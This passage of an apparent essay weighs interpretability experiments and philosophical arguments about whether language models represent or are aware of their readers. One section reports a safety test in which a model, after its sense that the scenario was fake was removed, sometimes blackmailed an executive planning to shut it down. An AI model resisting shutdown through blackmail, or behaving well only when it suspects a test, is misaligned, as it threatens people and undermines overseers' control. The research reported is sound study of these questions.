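J = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t].

Combining J with the weights that turn final activations into token scores gives a direction for every token in the vocabulary. Moving the activations along the "soccer" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce "soccer" at some point. Averaging over many texts picks out what the model is ready to produce in general, rather than what it is about to produce in one particular text.

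When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, the "soccer" direction was strongly active just before the answer. When they replaced it with the "rugby" direction, the model answered "rugby". They use the term "J-space" for the part of the activations that a few such directions can describe. For a typical concept, this part contained only 6% to 7% of the variation in the activations. But when they swapped only this part, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

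The most useful experiment on whether a model represents its reader used eight passages whose language was obvious but never stated. For a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model processed a question about it. The model said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish, and it could still detect an inserted French sentence. So the continuation suited a Spanish reader even though the model reported the wrong language.

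Another experiment used text with lines of roughly equal length. The model broke new lines in about the right place, although no numbers appeared in its J-space. When the model was asked how long a line was, numbers did appear there, and it answered 46. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed the answer to 65 but didn't affect where the model broke its lines. Information can therefore shape a text without being available for report, and become available when the model is asked about it.

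The same design would work for a reader's age. If a child asks about the moon, researchers could replace "child" with "adult" in the J-space, then ask the model who is writing to it, ask it to suggest a moon experiment, and measure its sentence length. If the first two answers changed while the sentences stayed short, the model would have access to the reader's age, but its simple style wouldn't depend on that access.

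Facts about a reader might not stay in the J-space for long. When Sonnet 4.5 read lists of unrelated words, only about six were in the J-space at a time, and in lists sorted by category, a new category replaced the old one within a few words. This fits the evidence that models look up facts about users when they need them.

### Higher-order states and experience

Some of the experiments also bear on higher-order states. The researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked what it detected. When they added the "lightning" direction during the user's message, the model usually reported lightning without having used the word earlier in its reply. This could be a report about its own state. But the model might also give that answer because the question calls for a word and "lightning" is the most available one, without representing "lightning"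 as its own thought.

Anthropic invited comments from the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop the workspace theory. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), they distinguish global availability from self-monitoring, which is a system's ability to gather information about itself and reason with it. They think the J-space meets the requirement for global availability and shows early signs of self-monitoring. Those signs seem to come from chatbot training, after which the J-space contains the Assistant's reactions, such as concern about safety, while the model is still reading the user's message. A reaction to the teacher's message is still different from a thought about how the model represents her.

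Dehaene and Naccache also point out that people often misreport how they reached a decision, and that a language model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with the method it used. "I assumed you were a teacher" could also be a reconstruction after the fact. Choi and colleagues' decoder often did at least as well as direct questions at revealing what a model assumed about its user, so a model's own report deserves no special trust.

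Felt experience is even harder to establish. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the strongest J-space contents while a model described its stream of consciousness, the model still wrote fluently, but in more mechanical language. The same happened when it described somebody else waiting by the phone for bad news. The J-space therefore affects how the model writes about experience in general, and such descriptions are poor evidence that the model has experiences itself.

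The researchers take no position on whether access involves experience. Dehaene and Naccache do, because in their theory, being conscious of something is nothing more than its entering the workspace. They still urge caution about comparing the model with people, because it has no body and no lasting memory of events. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an outside explanation of the work, concludes that the findings don't show whether Claude has subjective experience.

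### An intention that the model detects but doesn't act on

A model's reply can also fail to reflect information that is easy to find in its activations. *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026), an independent researcher's study of six open models, tested this with messages from people sharing something they had made. Every message ended with a line such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." In half of them, the sender had first said something that suggested a wish for recognition, such as that they were proud of the work. In the other half, the sender had first asked for blunt criticism.

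Kwon trained probes on the activations just before the reply and tested them on phrasings they hadn't seen. They identified what the sender wanted in every case, while a classifier that used only the words scored 48%, about the same as guessing. The replies were much less reliable. This is how often they gave people who wanted recognition a reply without unrequested feedback:

| Model | Normal replies | With steering toward recognition |
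|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

For the first three models, the improvement is larger than chance would explain. In the others, there was little to correct. Telling Qwen2.5-3B what the sender wanted worked almost as well as steering, at 93%. Telling it only to consider what the person was looking for lowered the share from 65% to 45%, apparently because that instruction made the model more likely to offer help.

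A sender's wish is more relevant to the reader than a Reddit commenter's gender was, because it concerns the reply she hopes to read. But the wording baseline is weaker than it looks, because a classifier that only counts words can't tell that "proud" and "pleased" are related. The probes could therefore be detecting a general contrast between pride and criticism. Kwon also tried messages that left the wish unstated, such as one about a birthday present for the sender's mother and another about an item for a portfolio. The probes were right 87% to 95% of the time on these messages, compared with 65% for the word-counting classifier.

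The steering has a similar problem. In Qwen2.5-3B, the same push reduced feedback from 77% to 7% when the sender had asked for criticism, as we'd expect if it made the model reluctant to criticize anyone. Kwon argues against this explanation because the steering direction was almost unrelated to a direction for giving feedback, with a cosine of 0.09 to 0.13 in the three models with the largest gap. But unrelated directions can have the same effect once later layers have processed them. A second pair of intentions, wanting support and wanting a solution, was also readable from the activations, but steering along its direction worked no better than random pushes.

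The probe results are therefore stronger than the causal ones. They show that the activations can contain information about what a reader wants even when that information has little effect on the reply.

### Treating the reader as someone who is there

A model can have access to information about a person without being aware of that person as a reader. Suppose the teacher asks for a short play about another teacher, who has a class of seven-year-olds and little money for lamps. The model could answer any question about this character and choose props she could afford. It might have as much information about her as about the user, but only the user can read the reply, misunderstand it or follow its advice.

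A model would be aware of the teacher as a reader only if it treated her as actually there. It should ask her to clarify an unclear request and warn her not to look at the sun during an eclipse, but it should not expect the character in the play to answer. The model can meet this requirement even if it is wrong about her being there. A program could be sending the teacher's messages, or she could have closed the window.

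The closest evidence comes from safety tests, in which models sometimes recognize that the situation isn't real. In one test that Gurnee and colleagues examined, an AI assistant with access to a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down that day. As Sonnet 4.5 read the emails, its J-space contained words such as "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". In 71% of runs, the model stated in its written reasoning that the scenario was a test.

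When the researchers then removed the directions for "fake", "simulation", "benchmark" and similar words, the share of runs in which the model mentioned a test fell to 3%. The model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none of 180 before the change. In most of the other runs, it refused on ethical grounds, so recognizing the test was only one of its reasons for behaving well.

This state meets the three conditions for a representation, because it carries information, affects the output and could be wrong. What the state represents is less clear. It may stand for a kind of text, since a story about an affair is "fictional" too. The executive is also not the reader. If the model takes the scenario to be a test, it treats the executive as not real, but it may still expect a researcher to read what it writes. Removing "fake" and "simulation" changes whether the model treats the executive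 as real, but may or may not change whether it expects a researcher to read the text. Researchers could separate these two assumptions by independently varying whether the executive is real and whether anyone will read the transcript.

Another case bears more directly on whether a model can identify whom it is talking to. An automated auditor, playing the user, asked Claude Opus 4.5 to search for something it was curious about, then supplied invented search results. The J-space contained "fake", "fraud" and "injection" (a term for hidden instructions meant to manipulate a model). Claude's reply left the results out without saying why. When the auditor asked whether the model had seen them, the J-space contained "honest" and "disclosure".

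The model had evidently detected that somebody was trying to deceive it. But the user it was preparing to be honest with was the same system that had written the fake results, and nothing in those words indicates that the model had made the connection. To identify who it was talking to, it would have had to attribute the deception to the participant waiting for an answer.

### The case against models having readers in mind

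Some philosophers and linguists think all this evidence is irrelevant, because addressing someone requires an intention. In the classic account, Paul Grice's "Meaning" (1957), a speaker who means something intends to produce an effect in an audience, and intends the audience's recognition of this intention to help produce it. Grice compares showing a man a photograph of his wife being too familiar with someone else with showing him a drawing of the same scene. The photograph would inform him even if he found it by accident, but the drawing informs him only if he realizes that somebody is trying to tell him something.

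"You could start with a ball and a lamp" is more like the drawing, since the teacher takes it as advice only on the assumption that it is meant as advice. If the model has no intentions toward her, on Grice's account it means nothing by the sentence, even if she finds it useful. Grice later extended the account to notices and diaries, whose writers may have only a kind of reader in mind. So someone who writes a "You are here" notice can have the required intention without knowing who will read it. The sceptic says that a language model, like the notice itself, has no intentions.

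Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues applied this view to language models in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). They argued that a model's text is not grounded in communicative intent, a model of the world, or "any model of the reader's state of mind", because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener.

Bender (2026) restates the position in the lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*. Language pairs form with meaning, but a language model's training supplies only form. Moreover, the conventional meaning of a sentence is only the first step in understanding a speaker. In one of Bender's examples, someone wonders whether to take an umbrella and asks if it is raining. The other person says yes, and later denies saying that an umbrella was needed. To follow this exchange, we must work out what each person was trying to do. Bender describes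 communication as a joint activity, even between people who are far apart, and points out that readers still imagine the mind of an absent author. On this view, the teacher imagines the mind that she seems to find in the chatbot's reply.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, turn the objection into a short argument. They argue that words have meanings on a particular occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, that language models don't have those intentions, and that their outputs are therefore meaningless. Their example for the first premise is the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window." If Sita says this while thinking of the animal, her sentence is about the animal, even if everyone else can see that the object is a baseball bat.

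What a speaker can mean also depends on the audience. In Britain, Sita can say "There is something in the boot" and mean the boot of a car, but she can't mean this in Toronto, because she has every reason to expect Canadians to think of footwear. Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore require speakers to have beliefs about how other people, or their own future selves, will understand them. These beliefs can be implicit, so a child who has never heard of conventions can have them.

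Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models don't have even implicit beliefs and intentions of this kind. Tokens often don't match units of meaning, and the token for "bat" gets the same numbers whether the text is about animals or sport. Training rewards only the prediction of tokens, and the choice among them is partly random. In one example, Sita gives directions that begin "You can take the F from Roosevelt Avenue". She draws on what she believes about the subway and wants to answer a question. On their view, the same words from a chatbot are strictly meaningless, and "you" refers to nobody. They accept that people can still learn true things from such outputs.

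### What experiments can test in this argument

The sceptical case combines a claim about what happens inside models with a theory of what meaning requires, and experiments can test only the claim about models.

Some of the evidence on that claim goes against the sceptics. Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that "bat" enters the first layer as the same numbers every time, but in later layers the activations at "bat" can differ after "cave" and after "baseball". They also describe implicit beliefs as internal units that correspond to things and vary with those things' properties, and implicit intentions as connections between such units and behavior. Activation studies can look for both. In one experiment by Gurnee and colleagues, replacing "France" with "China" changed a model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months,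 animals and numbers, such swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when their strength was doubled. A state that has the same role in so many answers is at least a candidate for a concept.

Steering along a model's representation of a user's income changed the prices the model suggested, so the claim that models have no model of the reader also seems too strong if it is about internal states. But income isn't a state of mind, and the causal evidence is weaker for states of mind such as intentions and beliefs. Kwon's steering may have affected criticism in general, and Kamdar couldn't reliably change a model's answers by steering its representation of the user's beliefs.

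The reason Bender and colleagues gave in 2021 is also less convincing now. Chatbot training usually includes people's reactions to replies, so readers do influence what the model learns. A sceptic can answer that a rating is just another number, and that a model can learn to get high ratings without forming any intention toward the people who give them.

Suppose researchers found a single state for "this reader doesn't know that the assembly has moved", and it controlled everything the model wrote to her. A sceptic could still say that the state has no content, because it only reflects patterns in text. Steering the state can't refute this objection, because it only shows what the state does, and the dispute is about what gives it content.

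Other philosophers reject the sceptics' theory of meaning. In a 2024 argument that Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss, Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen imagine Lucy, who has read on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Gödel actually proved it, and Lucy knows nothing else about Peano. Yet when she repeats the claim, she is talking about Peano, because she got the name from a community that uses it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a language model can refer in the same way, because its training text has a history of meaningful use. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever also hold that facts outside a speaker's mind can determine what words refer to.

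Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing a name still requires an intention. In Saul Kripke's example, someone hears the name "Napoleon" from other people and gives it to a pet aardvark, so they aren't using it to refer to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen had anticipated the point. They think any such intention must be very slight, because most speakers couldn't describe it. They see no clear argument either way about whether a language model can have it.

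Their reply works better for "Peano" than for "you". A community's past use can connect a name to one man, but something in the present conversation has to determine who "you" refers to. If knowing whose turn it is to speak is enough to determine this, the fact that the model's "you" refers to the teacher is no evidence that the model is aware of the teacher. If the speaker's intention is needed, the reply doesn't avoid the dispute about intentions.

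Meaning and awareness are also partly independent. A model could have access to information about its reader even if the sceptics are right that its words mean nothing, and if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, its words could be meaningful without such access.

### The argument from fit to awareness

When users say that a chatbot knows who it is talking to, they often reason from how well its reply suits them. Written out in full for the teacher, the argument goes like this:

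1. The reply suits the teacher.
2. A reply suits its reader only if the model represents that reader.
3. If a model represents its reader, it can report what it represents and use it for any task.
4. If it can do that, it is aware of the reader as someone who is there.
5. Therefore, the model is aware of the teacher.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but premise 2 is false. A model can produce a reply that suits the teacher without having any state that represents her. Training on other people's ratings, copying the prompt's style, the topic and a sensible default can each be enough.

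A more cautious version says only that a good fit makes a representation more likely. Let F be a good fit and Z a state that represents the reader. By Bayes' rule, the odds of Z after we observe F are

odds(Z | F) = odds(Z) × P(F | Z) / P(F | not Z).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that models with a representation of their reader produce a good fit 90% of the time and models without one produce it 80% of the time. A good fit then raises the odds that a model has the representation by a factor of only 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125, which would move a 50% estimate to about 53%. A good fit is strong evidence only where it would be rare without a representation, as with an attribute that the researchers invented for the experiment.

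Researchers could also drop premise 2 and use steering to show that the model represents the teacher. The argument would then fail at premise 3, because a state can affect a text without being available for report. Sonnet 4.5 broke its lines in the right place while the line length was absent from its J-space, and a representation of the teacher could likewise shape a reply while absent from the J-space.

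Premise 4 would fail even for a model with full access. A chatbot can report Sherlock Holmes's address, profession and taste in music, and use them to choose him a birthday present, but that doesn't mean it expects Holmes to read the reply.
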